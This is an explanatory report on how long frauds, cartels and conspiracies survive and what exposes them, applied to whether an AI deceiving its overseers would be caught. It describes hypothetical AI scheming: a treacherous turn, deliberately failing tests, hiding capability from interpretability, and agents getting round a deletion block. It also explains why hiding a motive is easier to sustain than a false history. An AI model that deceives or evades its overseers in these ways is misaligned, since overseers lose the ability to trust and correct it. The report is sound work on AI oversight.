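# How long large deceptions survive and what exposes them

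## What counts as a large deception and when it is exposed

Frauds, cartels, spy careers, secret state programmes and doping in sport all depend on keeping other people in a false belief, often for years. Economists, accountants and historians have studied how long such deceptions last and what ends them. The answer now also matters to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, who want to know whether a capable AI's lies would expose it if it deceived its overseers for months or years. Some people expect large lies to be exposed by their own contradictions, while others expect a capable deceiver to outlast the people watching it. Human cases can help settle this only if the terms are defined exactly, because a change of definition can turn a two-year deception into a six-year one.

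### Deception, confederates and size

In this report, deception means deliberately causing and maintaining a false belief in people who would act differently if they knew the truth. Philosophers dispute nearly every word of such definitions. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers would also include sustaining a false belief that the other person would otherwise have dropped, which is most of what a long fraud involves. A deceiver doesn't have to lie. Someone trying to catch a thief can pack a bag as though leaving on holiday, without making any statement, and someone who says only true things can still deceive by choosing which ones to say.

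A lie deceives only if someone believes it. Attempts that fail within the hour also rarely leave a case file, so histories of deception mostly cover lies that worked for a while.

It is harder to establish that someone intended to deceive than that they succeeded. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers 216 cases at large American companies. The cases settled before any court reached a verdict, almost always with no admission of wrongdoing. The economists call them frauds for convenience, but concede that some may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

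A confederate is anyone who knows of the deception and either helps it or keeps quiet. The term includes a colleague who noticed and said nothing, whom a count of perpetrators would leave out.

There is no agreed threshold for a "large" deception. Sensible measures are the money at stake, the number of people deceived, the number who know, and the years it lasts. A case can be large on one measure and small on the others. A doping cyclist, for example, may deceive millions of spectators with the help of three confederates. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' (ACFE) report and the main survey of fraud by employees, covers 2,402 cases with a median loss of $104,000 and a median duration of 12 months. Most of these are not large by any measure, though a fifth cost $1 million or more and 5 percent ran for over five years. Frauds with three or more perpetrators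 cost about six times as much as frauds with one, but the median duration was 12 months for both. Dyck and colleagues looked only at companies with at least $750 million in assets, so the two studies' findings describe quite different populations.

### Four dates that people confuse

A deception is exposed when someone able to act accepts that it took place, which can be years after the first suspicion. Its duration runs from its start to its exposure, or to its end if it stops without anyone finding out. Published figures often use other dates, which makes a large difference to the reported duration.

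Suppose the finance chief of a hypothetical company starts booking fake sales in January 2012. In June 2014 a warehouse clerk tells her manager that the stock does not match the sales, and the manager does nothing. In March 2018 a regulator examines the books and concludes that the sales were fake. It announces the case that September. The company has thrown out its older paperwork, so the earliest false invoice anyone can produce dates from January 2013.

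| Date taken as the end | Counted from the true start | Counted from the earliest proof |
|---|---|---|
| First warning (June 2014) | 2 years 5 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Regulator accepts the truth (March 2018) | 6 years 2 months | 5 years 2 months |
| Public disclosure (September 2018) | 6 years 8 months | 5 years 8 months |

By the definition above, this deception lasted six years and two months. Someone who thinks the clerk's warning should have been enough will say two and a half years, but that is the time until evidence appeared, not until evidence exposed the deception.

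Real cases raise the same problems, especially in dating the start. For cartels, in which competing firms secretly agree on prices or divide up a market, the official start is either the earliest date for which there is evidence or a date negotiated by the firms and the competition authority. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, point out that both methods tend to understate how long the cartel lasted.

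The order of the later dates also varies. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, traced 585 enforcement actions by US authorities over false company accounts. Their timeline has four stages: the violation, a "trigger event" that draws the regulator's attention, an investigation, and formal proceedings. They could date the trigger in 371 cases. In more than half of those cases, the trigger was the company's own announcement of irregularities in its accounts, so the public heard before the regulator had established anything. Share prices fell by an average of 25 percent on the day of the trigger. Investors can act, and they had accepted that something was wrong, so for them exposure came at the trigger, before the regulator made its findings.

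Dates taken from a ready-made database can be years out. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, 2017) reports a comparison of four widely used databases with the full histories of 1,243 cases. News of a case typically came out over several years, in about ten separate announcements. The databases recorded the first public revelation late, by an average of 109 days in the best of them and 1,008 days in the worst. An earlier version of the same work, *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014), explains how the researchers established the true first date. The regulator had named it in 72 percent of cases, and the researchers worked out the rest from lawsuits, corrected accounts and notices of investigation.

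A deception may end when the employer discovers it, without the public ever learning of it. In the ACFE survey, 46 percent of the cases never went to the police, and fear of bad publicity was a reason in about a third of those.

### How a deception can end

The possible endings fall into seven kinds:

- A tip, which is information that a person inside or outside the organisation volunteers and that starts the discovery.
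- An audit, which is a planned check of records or behaviour by someone whose task is to look for error or deceit.
- A contradiction that someone follows up: a mismatch between what the deceiver says or shows and some other statement, record or measurement.
- An accident, such as a letter that reaches the wrong desk.
- A confession by someone involved.
- Collapse for unrelated reasons. The money runs out, or the members of a cartel fall out with each other, and the scheme stops whether or not anyone learns of it.
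- Voluntary disclosure, as when a government declassifies a programme that no longer needs to be secret.

One case can involve several of these causes. At the invented company, the clerk noticed a contradiction and reported it, but the tip did not expose the deception. Suppose an audit four years later found the same mismatch, and the finance chief confessed when the auditors showed it to him. A researcher who has to record one cause could defend choosing the contradiction, the tip, the audit or the confession.

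The usual statistics do not count how often contradictions expose lies. The ACFE survey sorts cases under headings such as tips, internal audit, document examination, account reconciliation, accident and confession, but it has no heading for contradictions. When a bookkeeper notices that two ledgers disagree, the survey counts the case as a tip if she calls a hotline, and as an account reconciliation if she was checking the ledgers as part of her job.

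Dyck and colleagues read roughly 800 news articles per case to find who set off the events that exposed the fraud. A research assistant and at least one of the three economists coded each case independently, and all three economists discussed the doubtful ones. A year later they coded every case again without looking at their earlier answers. Their results sometimes contradict the popular story. At Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, the press credited Sherron Watkins, an employee. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because the scandal was already becoming public when Watkins's information sped it up. They could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off whoever they named, so their figures may understate the role of insiders.

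Collapse and discovery are just as easy to confuse. Harrington and Wei give the example of a customer who complains about prices. The firms hear of the complaint and abandon their cartel, and the authority opens a formal investigation afterwards. The cartel appears to have collapsed on its own before it was discovered, but the complaint caused the collapse.

### Hazard rates and selection bias

The hazard rate is the chance that a deception that has survived so far will end in the next period. Suppose it is a constant 10 percent a year. Of 100 deceptions, 90 survive the first year, 81 the second and about 73 the third. Half have ended after about 6.6 years, because 0.9 to the power of 6.6 is roughly 0.5. The average lifespan is longer, at ten years, because a few deceptions last much longer than most, with about 12 of the 100 surviving past 20 years.

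Engineers use the same quantity for the failure of machine parts. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the general form as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where f(t) is the density of endings at age t and 1 − F(t) is the share of cases that have lasted to that age. If H(t) is the hazard accumulated up to age t, the share surviving is e^(−H(t)).

A deception's hazard rate can change as it gets older. It should rise if contradictions accumulate, and fall if deceivers learn from practice and overseers stop looking. Much of the disagreement about a lying AI is about which of these happens.

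A hazard rate also depends on which endings it includes. Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has on average a 17 percent chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both. The chance of discovery alone may be a good deal lower, but data on the lifespans of discovered cartels cannot separate discovery from collapse. Economists had often misread an earlier estimate of about 15 percent as the chance of getting caught, and Harrington admits he made the same mistake.

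Selection bias is the error that comes from judging all deceptions by the discovered ones. Its direction is not obvious. Some economists have argued that uncaught cartels must last longer than caught ones, and others that many cartels form and dissolve too quickly for anyone to notice. Harrington and Wei showed that the average duration is biased only when cartels differ in their chances of collapse or discovery, because if all cartels face the same chances, the discovered ones are a fair sample.

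In a made-up example, 100 clumsy deceptions each face a 30 percent chance of exposure every year, and 100 skilled ones face a 3 percent chance. After ten years, investigators have found about 97 of the clumsy ones and 26 of the skilled ones. Anyone who reads the case files will think that about four in five deceptions are clumsy, when only half are. Even someone who knew of all 200 would see the yearly exposure rate among those still hidden fall from 16.5 percent in the first year to about 4 percent in the tenth. The rate falls because investigators have already found most of the clumsy deceptions, not because any deception becomes safer with age.

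The detection likelihood is the share of all deceptions of a given kind that anyone ever finds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that it is only about a third for corporate fraud in normal times. The ACFE survey cannot supply such a figure because it leaves out undetected and unsolved frauds. Each examiner describes only the largest fraud he or she investigated in the period, and only if the investigation is complete and the culprit reasonably certain.

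### Scheming by an AI

Scheming means that an AI pretends to share its overseers' aims in order to pursue different ones, but definitions differ in which cases they include. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as "covert pursuit of misaligned goals", meaning goals that depart from what the AI's developers or users intend. *SchemeArena* (2026), a project that stress-tests AI agents, gives its human annotators a narrower definition, under which the agent must be deliberately hiding its pursuit of a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power. *Scheming in the wild* describes coding agents that got round a block on deleting files in order to finish a task, which can count as scheming under the first definition but probably not under the second. Its count of 698 real-world incidents also includes behaviour that only resembles scheming or might lead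 to it.

Overseers cannot observe a hidden aim directly, and a schemer's answer to a question about its aims would be weak evidence. They have to infer the aim from what the AI does, the records it leaves, or the numerical activity inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) details the problems with each method. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. A false statement alone does not qualify, since the model may just be wrong.

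Behaviour alone often fits more than one explanation. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be fooling its owner, or may have learned only that whining opens doors. One test is to see whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues discuss an AI model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may have picked up a habit of phrasing. Experimenters can vary the situation, as with the dog, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

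Records include the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Smith and colleagues consider this reasoning a sound basis for labelling deception in 2025 models, but perhaps not in later ones, because it may not match the process that produces the answer. If written reasoning is unreliable, researchers have to examine the model's internals instead. To test a detector that reads those internals, they need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not yet have them.

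## The case that large lies collapse under their own contradictions

Many people believe that lies are hard to keep up. In AI safety, this belief supports a prediction that an AI with bad aims would give itself away before it became good enough at lying to hide them. The best-known argument for this prediction comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human abilities across most kinds of task.

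### Why faking values might be harder than having them

Goertzel was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had described a "treacherous turn" in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Goertzel considers a system whose intelligence grows from below human level to human level. Its teachers show it some version of human values, consistently and thoroughly, in real situations as well as in the abstract. It has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what they ask. Goertzel thinks such a system will very probably come to act on human values, because a learner with limited resources will find it much simpler to have the values than to fake them.

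Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had stressed that human values are complicated, so an arbitrarily chosen AI would be unlikely to share them. Goertzel agrees that they are complicated but thinks this also makes them hard to fake. A system that has the values can act on them, while one that is faking must work out what such a system would do in each new situation and keep track of its own aims and when it can safely pursue them. In the version that the IEET, a technology think tank, put online, Goertzel appeals to the everyday observation that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He also points out that people who live in a foreign culture very often end up sincerely adopting it.

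Richard Loosemore, another critic of Bostrom, partly inspired Goertzel's argument. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise human happiness and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, while fully understanding that nobody meant this. Loosemore argues that such a system would have made equally absurd choices much earlier, such as writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks, and its programmers would have noticed. But this only covers an AI that sincerely tries to follow instructions but does it badly. An AI that understood its instructions and only pretended to care about them would stack the blocks correctly. Goertzel's argument about how demanding it is to fake is meant to cover that case too.

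Goertzel concedes that his thesis is far from proven and may hold for some designs more than others. It depends heavily on the condition about computing power, since a system with plenty to spare could do the extra work of pretending. The thesis also covers AI only up to the human level. Goertzel has a second thesis about what happens beyond that level, but there he assumes that the AI already has human values and isn't faking them.

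Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, named Goertzel's scenario the "sordid stumble". In this scenario, an AI that lacks the values people want reveals this through its behaviour before it can deceive them. To deceive them, it has to learn that people object to some behaviour and then how to fake the alternative, and it will probably have shown the behaviour before it has learned both. People are still smarter than the AI and in control of it then, so they can reprogram it or shut it down.

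Baum and colleagues found the stumble much more plausible than the treacherous turn, and weighted the two views 0.9 and 0.1 in a rough model of the risk of catastrophe. They had low confidence in these numbers and offered them mainly as an illustration. One of their reasons was that AIs could already learn complex tasks such as recognising faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with a web of lies. That described the AIs of 2017 and does little to support the same weights today. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives another reason for doubt. Many tasks may reward a system for becoming more capable in general, while few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has, so it could become skilled at deception before it acquires good values.

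Baum and colleagues also point out that the stumble concerns only the AI's skill. An unskilled deceiver can succeed if nobody is trying hard to catch it.

### Why one lie needs others

Goertzel takes it as common knowledge that lies get complicated. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, Yudkowsky (2008) tries to explain why. Events have causes and effects, so facts are linked in a network, and a false statement has to fit the facts around it. If someone shows a geologist a pebble and says it came from a certain beach, the geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough. The liar doesn't know what geologists know, so he can't tell which other facts he would need to change.

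A lie also leads to more lies when people ask about it. In Yudkowsky's example, a man says he was away on a business trip. When asked what it was about, he says he was in confidential negotiations with a major client. The other person offers to call his boss to thank him, so the man has to say the boss is out of the office. In a follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky adds that lies can spread from particular facts to general rules. Someone who wants to deny that humans evolved would have to misdescribe almost every part of the body. It's easier to misdescribe the theory of evolution, and then what scientists mean by a "theory".

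A lie can become easier to expose over time, even if nobody questions the liar. Yudkowsky mentions rapists convicted years later on evidence they hadn't realised they could leave, because the methods for reading it had improved.

Yudkowsky accepts that "not all lies are uncovered, not all liars are punished," and that some links between facts are too weak to use. A penny's gravity affects the Moon, but nobody could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. He also reports a geologist's correction that most driveway pebbles come from beaches. A geologist therefore couldn't catch someone who passed one off as a beach pebble, but could catch someone who did the same with a mountain pebble. Yudkowsky takes this as support for his argument, since he hadn't known which lie was dangerous. But it also means that a liar who doesn't know this may happen to choose a safe lie.

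One reader of the 2008 essay raised the case of an AI that falsely denies having adopted a goal that would eventually destroy humanity. The reader could see no way to expose the lie until the AI began to pursue the goal. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a lie about an inner aim may conflict with nothing that overseers can easily see, whereas a lie about a business trip conflicts with tickets, diaries and other people's memories. The argument is stronger if the AI's aim affects its everyday work.

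### Counting what a liar has to keep straight

Suppose an employee stays at home on Tuesday and tells her manager that she visited a client in Leeds. He asks how she travelled, whom she met and what they agreed, and each answer is another false statement. Someone could check each false statement against outside evidence, such as the client's account, and against each of her other false statements. For n false statements, there are n outside checks and n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or n(n + 1)/2 checks in total. The last column below assumes that someone carries out every check and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing her.

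| Questions answered | False statements | Possible checks | Chance the lie survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 81% |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 52% |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 10% |

The first question adds two checks and about a 2 percent risk of exposure, while the twentieth adds 21 checks and a 19 percent risk. A colleague who really went to Leeds could answer the same twenty questions from memory, and apart from honest mistakes, her answers would agree with each other and with the records.

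The hazard rises so steeply only because every new answer could conflict with every old one. In reality, most pairs of statements have little to do with each other. For example, what she ate for lunch can't contradict the price she agreed. If each answer bears on just two earlier ones, twenty questions produce 60 checks, and the lie survives 55 percent of the time. Each question after the first adds three checks and about a 3 percent risk of failure, so the hazard stays constant even as the lies accumulate and the total risk grows.

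The employee could also decline to answer, and Yudkowsky agrees that silence is safer than lying. Her manager may not check anything. Some proposals for overseeing AI try to remove this problem by having a motivated opponent do the checking. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge.

### What Machiavelli, Popper and Keeley argued

The idea that conspiracies tend to fail is much older than AI, but its best-known defenders meant different things by it.

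In a long chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, published in 1531, Niccolò Machiavelli wrote that most plots against rulers fail, and that betrayal is a major reason. Anyone who hears of a plot can profit by reporting it, and he considered discovery almost certain once more than three or four people know. He therefore advised plotters to tell their confederates only when it was time to act. But he also described how plots are discovered by inference, and one of his examples involves a contradiction. In AD 65 a Roman named Scaevinus, who was plotting to kill the emperor Nero, made his will, freed slaves and had a dagger sharpened. One of his freedmen guessed what this meant and reported him. Scaevinus had been seen in a long private conversation with another plotter, Natalis, and when the two men gave different accounts of it, they had to confess.

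In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued against the idea that whatever happens in society happens because some group planned it. He accepted that conspiracies occur but held that conspirators rarely get the result they want, because actions in a complex society have unintended consequences. A plot could fail to achieve its aim and still stay secret forever, so Popper's argument doesn't directly support the view that large lies are eventually exposed.

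In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley asks when it is reasonable to reject a conspiracy theory. He doesn't think people can dismiss them all in advance, since Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair were real. But if years of investigation turn up nothing, a believer has to suppose that more and more officials, journalists and investigators are part of the cover-up. Keeley thinks the theory becomes unwarranted once it requires distrust of nearly everyone. He also thinks modern bureaucracies leak too much to keep an explosive secret for long, an intuition that the physicist David Grimes turned into a mathematical model in 2016.

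Keeley's argument depends on there being people who are free to investigate and would report what they found. Where such people exist, their long silence is some evidence that there is nothing to find.

### What a clean record can show about an AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws a similar inference from a lack of evidence. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6 and whether it might have a "coherent misaligned goal", meaning a dangerous aim that it pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic argues that people had used its earlier models so widely, including in fairly high-stakes work, that such a goal would probably have produced warning signs, and it had seen none. It infers that its usual way of building models tends not to produce such goals. Because Opus 4.6 is similar in training and capability to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, Anthropic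 considers it very unlikely to have one either.

Two further observations support the inference. A model that was faking good behaviour in tests should have behaved differently at least sometimes in real use, but Anthropic found no major safety-relevant change between the two in its past models. And when testers tried to get Opus 4.5 to scheme, it did so with too little subtlety.

Anthropic acknowledges a gap in the argument. A model might do nothing harmful, or only things that would go unnoticed for many months, because it couldn't risk getting caught. Its clean record would then not be good evidence of its aims. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to the current frontier, because it would expect to see intermediate failures first. This reasoning is close to the sordid stumble, except that the revealing failures could come from an earlier model.

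How much a clean record tells us depends on how likely wide use is to expose a hidden goal. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that models without one never cause a false alarm. If wide use would expose a hidden goal 80 percent of the time, a clean record lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If it would expose a careful schemer only 10 percent of the time, a clean record lowers the chance only to about 4.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the dispute is mostly about how well a schemer could hide.

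METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which makes the same main claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It adds that METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This evidence is more direct than Anthropic's because it comes from the model in question. But it covers only weeks, while the median human fraud in the ACFE survey lasted 12 months.

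METR was more doubtful about reasoning from one model to the next. It thought the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 were too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance, and it wanted experimental evidence that changes of that size don't alter a model's aims. It was also uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic relied less on the argument when it assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which only a limited group of outside customers could use. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) still counted past experience as some evidence, but gave it less weight because the jump in capability was larger than those between previous releases. The update also stated Anthropic's belief that its earlier models lacked the skill to hide such goals reliably across a high volume of use, an assumption that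 becomes harder to defend as models improve.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company also disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release. A model that the public never uses can't build up the kind of record that reassured METR.

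### What the view predicts

If large lies collapse under their own contradictions, then the longer a deception has lasted, the more likely it should be to be exposed in the next year, because false statements accumulate and methods of checking improve. The risk should also rise with the number of statements the deceiver has to make. A company that publishes false accounts every quarter should be caught sooner than a group that only has to keep quiet. A widely used AI with a hidden aim would make far more statements than any fraudster, so it should be especially likely to be caught, provided that the aim affects what it says and that someone compares its answers.

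The view also predicts that discovery usually begins when someone notices a contradiction, even in cases attributed to a tip or an audit. Testing this requires finding out what the informant or auditor noticed first. The prediction that deceptions become riskier with age is harder to test. Because clumsy deceptions tend to be exposed early, the rate of exposure among the remaining ones can fall even while the risk to each is rising.

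## The case that a capable deceiver can outlast its overseers

We can't infer what share of all deceptions fail from the known ones, however many there are. People who think large lies collapse can point to hundreds that did, but only the people involved in a lie know about it while it is still working.

The philosopher David Coady argues in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories* (2018) that two programmes under President George W. Bush stayed secret for years, arguably for as long as the government wanted. One was spying on Americans without court orders, and the other was the CIA's torture of prisoners at hidden sites. Sunstein and Vermeule, two law professors, had cited both as evidence that government action in open societies doesn't usually stay secret for very long. The only person to go to prison over the torture programme was a CIA whistleblower. If a conspiracy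 needs long secrecy to succeed, the ones we know about are the unsuccessful ones, which may not resemble the rest.

This doesn't show that most conspiracies succeed, since the unknown failure rate could still be high. Another philosopher, Kurtis Hagen, goes a little further in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He sees reason to think that at least some kinds of conspiracy don't tend to fail, since intelligence agencies presumably run covert operations all the time and leaks that foil them seem fairly rare. He also disputes David Grimes's mathematical model of leaks.

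Hagen also considers another of Coady's arguments, that a conspiracy can be exposed without having failed, because it has to stay secret only until the conspirators have what they wanted. Hagen suggests the propaganda for the Iraq war as an example. Some fairly mainstream sources came to accept that it was a real conspiracy, but too late to matter. One could reply that exposure is a kind of failure, and the relevant kind when asking whether a decades-old plot is still hidden. Hagen accepts this but doubts that the plots we know about are a good guide, since people who need a secret to last for decades may plan and cover up more carefully than people who need it to last a few months.

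A conspiracy might also survive even if a member talks, because outsiders find it hard to tell a true confession from a false one. Hagen lists several apparent confessions to famous assassinations that never changed the official account, though he doesn't claim that they are true.

Some conspiracies also have very few members who could talk, and a deceiver working alone has no confederates who could. Ross (2022) concludes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the argument "someone would have talked" doesn't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. Keeley argued that a conspiracy would have to grow to include its investigators, but Ross answers that the conspirators can mislead investigators instead of recruiting them.

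### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to AI in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a period in which driverless cars and military robots cause occasional accidents. Each generation is smarter and has fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a more general AI and test it in a closed environment. It behaves well, and behaves better as they make it smarter, so they let it out.

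Bostrom argues that a trend toward cooperative behavior in tests can be real and still reverse, because researchers have tested the AI only while it was weak. At that stage, cooperating is the best way for it to get what it wants. Once people can no longer stop it, it no longer needs to cooperate and acts on its own aims without warning.

Such an AI might also hide how capable it is. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by the legal scholar John Danaher, quotes passages from Bostrom's book in which the AI underreports its progress and deliberately fails some of the harder tests. If it suspects that programmers are monitoring its internal workings, it adjusts its thinking too. Bostrom does allow for a short interval between the AI first realising that it should deceive people and hiding that realisation. The sordid stumble, in which a badly disposed AI gives itself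 away early, requires this interval to be long enough for people to notice something, but Bostrom thinks the AI might hide the realisation quickly.

Two of his variations are even harder to catch. In one, the AI gives up its own survival and malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it will put more trust in their next system, which has a similar goal. In the other, the developers give an AI the goal of making the project's sponsor happy, and for years it does this by being helpful and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it had nothing to hide, so even a perfect search of its past statements would find no lie, and if it is already strong enough to act, it never needs to lie.

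### How much good behaviour should reassure us

One obvious precaution is to test an AI many times in realistic conditions and release it only if it always behaves well. This helps only to the extent that a deceptive AI would do worse on the tests than an honest one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says how much:

new odds of deception = old odds × (chance that a deceptive system behaves well ÷ chance that an honest one does)

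Suppose we start with a 10 percent chance that a system is deceptive, which is odds of 1 to 9. An honest system behaves well in 99 percent of tests, since it sometimes makes mistakes, and a deceptive one in 95 percent. One good result multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and lowers the chance of deception from 10 percent to 9.6 percent. It takes 59 good results in a row to get below 1 percent. A more careful deceiver takes much longer to rule out:

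| Good results in a row | Deceiver behaves well 95% of the time | 98.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% |

In the last column, the deceptive system behaves well exactly as often as the honest one, so no number of good results changes the chance of deception. In the first column, good results are reassuring because a deceiver that slips 5 percent of the time would almost certainly have slipped at least once in 100 tests. A single slip would be much more informative than a single success, raising the chance of deception from 10 percent to 36 percent.

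The table assumes that every test gives the deceiver a new chance to make a mistake. If the deceiver has learned to pass one kind of test, a thousand more of that kind may add almost nothing to the chance of catching it, so a record of millions of ordinary conversations can be weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

Danaher worries that if good behaviour never counts as evidence, we would have had to suspect IBM's Watson or Google's self-driving car of biding its time. He compares this to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone sensibly ignores in daily life. This may be a reason to drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn or, if a very intelligent system could bide its time like this, a reason for much more caution. Danaher presents both arguments and thinks the debate needs better standards for what counts as possible or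 probable.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence. They think the same applies to the idea that AIs that seem friendly are secretly hostile. But the cookies barely change the probability of a poisoning, and we dismiss it because we know enough about colleagues to think it was tiny to begin with. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to have a hidden aim to begin with, so the analogy doesn't settle the question.

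Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory compatible with every possible observation would be worthless. Bostrom's theory can avoid this problem because it predicts that a deceptive AI will look honest when it thinks people are watching and can still stop it. Overseers could test this by observing what the AI does when it wrongly believes they aren't watching, or by examining its internal workings, though a capable enough AI might anticipate both.

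### When the number of known lies goes down

Evidence of deception becomes harder to interpret once overseers start correcting what they find. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, gives an example. Suppose developers notice their AI systems behaving deceptively, such as by writing software that falsifies a website's loading times when asked to make the site faster. They change the training and then find fewer such cases. Karnofsky writes that the AI may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when it would get caught, so that it now deceives only when it can get away with it.

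He calls this the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while his rivals failed drug tests, but who had been doping throughout.

Suppose an AI deceives its overseers 100 times a month and they catch 40. After the new training, they catch 10. The AI may now be deceiving them only 25 times a month while they still catch 40 percent, or it may still be deceiving them 100 times while they catch only 10 percent. The overseers can't tell which from the count alone.

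Karnofsky thinks the third explanation could be good news if auditors checked enough real work that the AI had to expect to be caught. He thinks two broad kinds of research might help. Interpretability studies what happens inside a model. Stronger supervision could come from AI systems with more resources than the one they supervise, or from random audits with extra effort put into finding deception.

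An AI might behave well for as long as people control it, and no one can safely test what it would do after that. Karnofsky calls this the "King Lear problem", after the king whose daughters flatter him while he is deciding who gets the kingdom and show their contempt once they have it. He contrasts it with the case of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. He guesses that independent road tests helped regulators find out. Nobody can run an equivalent test on an AI by giving it a real chance to take over.

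### Why a capable reasoner keeps finding deception useful

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects it to be difficult to train the tendency to deceive out of an AI altogether. He explains why in *Truth and Advantage*, a response on MIRI's website to a draft of Karnofsky's essay. If an AI could achieve some of its goals better by deceiving its operators, that is a fact about the world, like the shape of the Earth, and it stays true however training changes the AI's habits.

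Soares sees three ways to stop an AI from acting on the fact that deception would serve its goals. Developers could make this false, but he thinks that is as hard as the whole problem of giving an AI the right goals. They could keep the AI from noticing the fact. Or they could let the AI notice it but keep the AI from taking advantage of it.

To show why the second is hard, he imagines trying to keep an AI from learning that the Earth is round. Feeding a weak AI the writings of people who think the Earth is flat is enough. A more capable one learns about shadows, trigonometry and the positions of two Egyptian cities, and works out that the Earth is round and how big it is. The developers can't block trigonometry without ruining the AI for useful work, and if they block one route, it will find another. They may get no warning, because each skill develops gradually and harmlessly but the AI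 can combine them all at once.

This reverses Yudkowsky's argument about entangled facts. Here the overseers are trying to maintain a false picture, and the AI is like the geologist in his example, who notices that a pebble doesn't match the story told about it.

Soares expects the third approach to fail for a similar reason. Training can make an AI averse to the forms of deception it has encountered, but the AI may later recognize the same opportunity in more abstract terms that don't trigger the aversion. His example is Paul Tibbets, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima although his mother probably taught him not to hurt people. Soares admits that he offers little defence of his claim that advantages are as hard to hide from an AI as truths. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people often know that a lie would benefit them and don't tell it. The argument also shows only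 that an AI would keep noticing the benefit of deception, not that it would have the other skills needed to deceive people well for years.

### Hiding a motive is cheaper than inventing a history

The employee in the previous section told her manager that she had visited a client in Leeds when she had stayed at home. Suppose instead that she did visit, but went because she wanted to ask the client for a job. She can truthfully answer twenty questions about the train, the meeting and the agreement. She needs to lie only if he asks why she was keen to go.

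After twenty questions, the lie about the invented trip had only a 10 percent chance of surviving. With the real trip, she needs only one false statement. Even if the manager could check it against outside evidence and each of her twenty true answers, that would be 21 checks instead of 231. At the same 1 percent risk per check, the lie would have an 81 percent chance of surviving.

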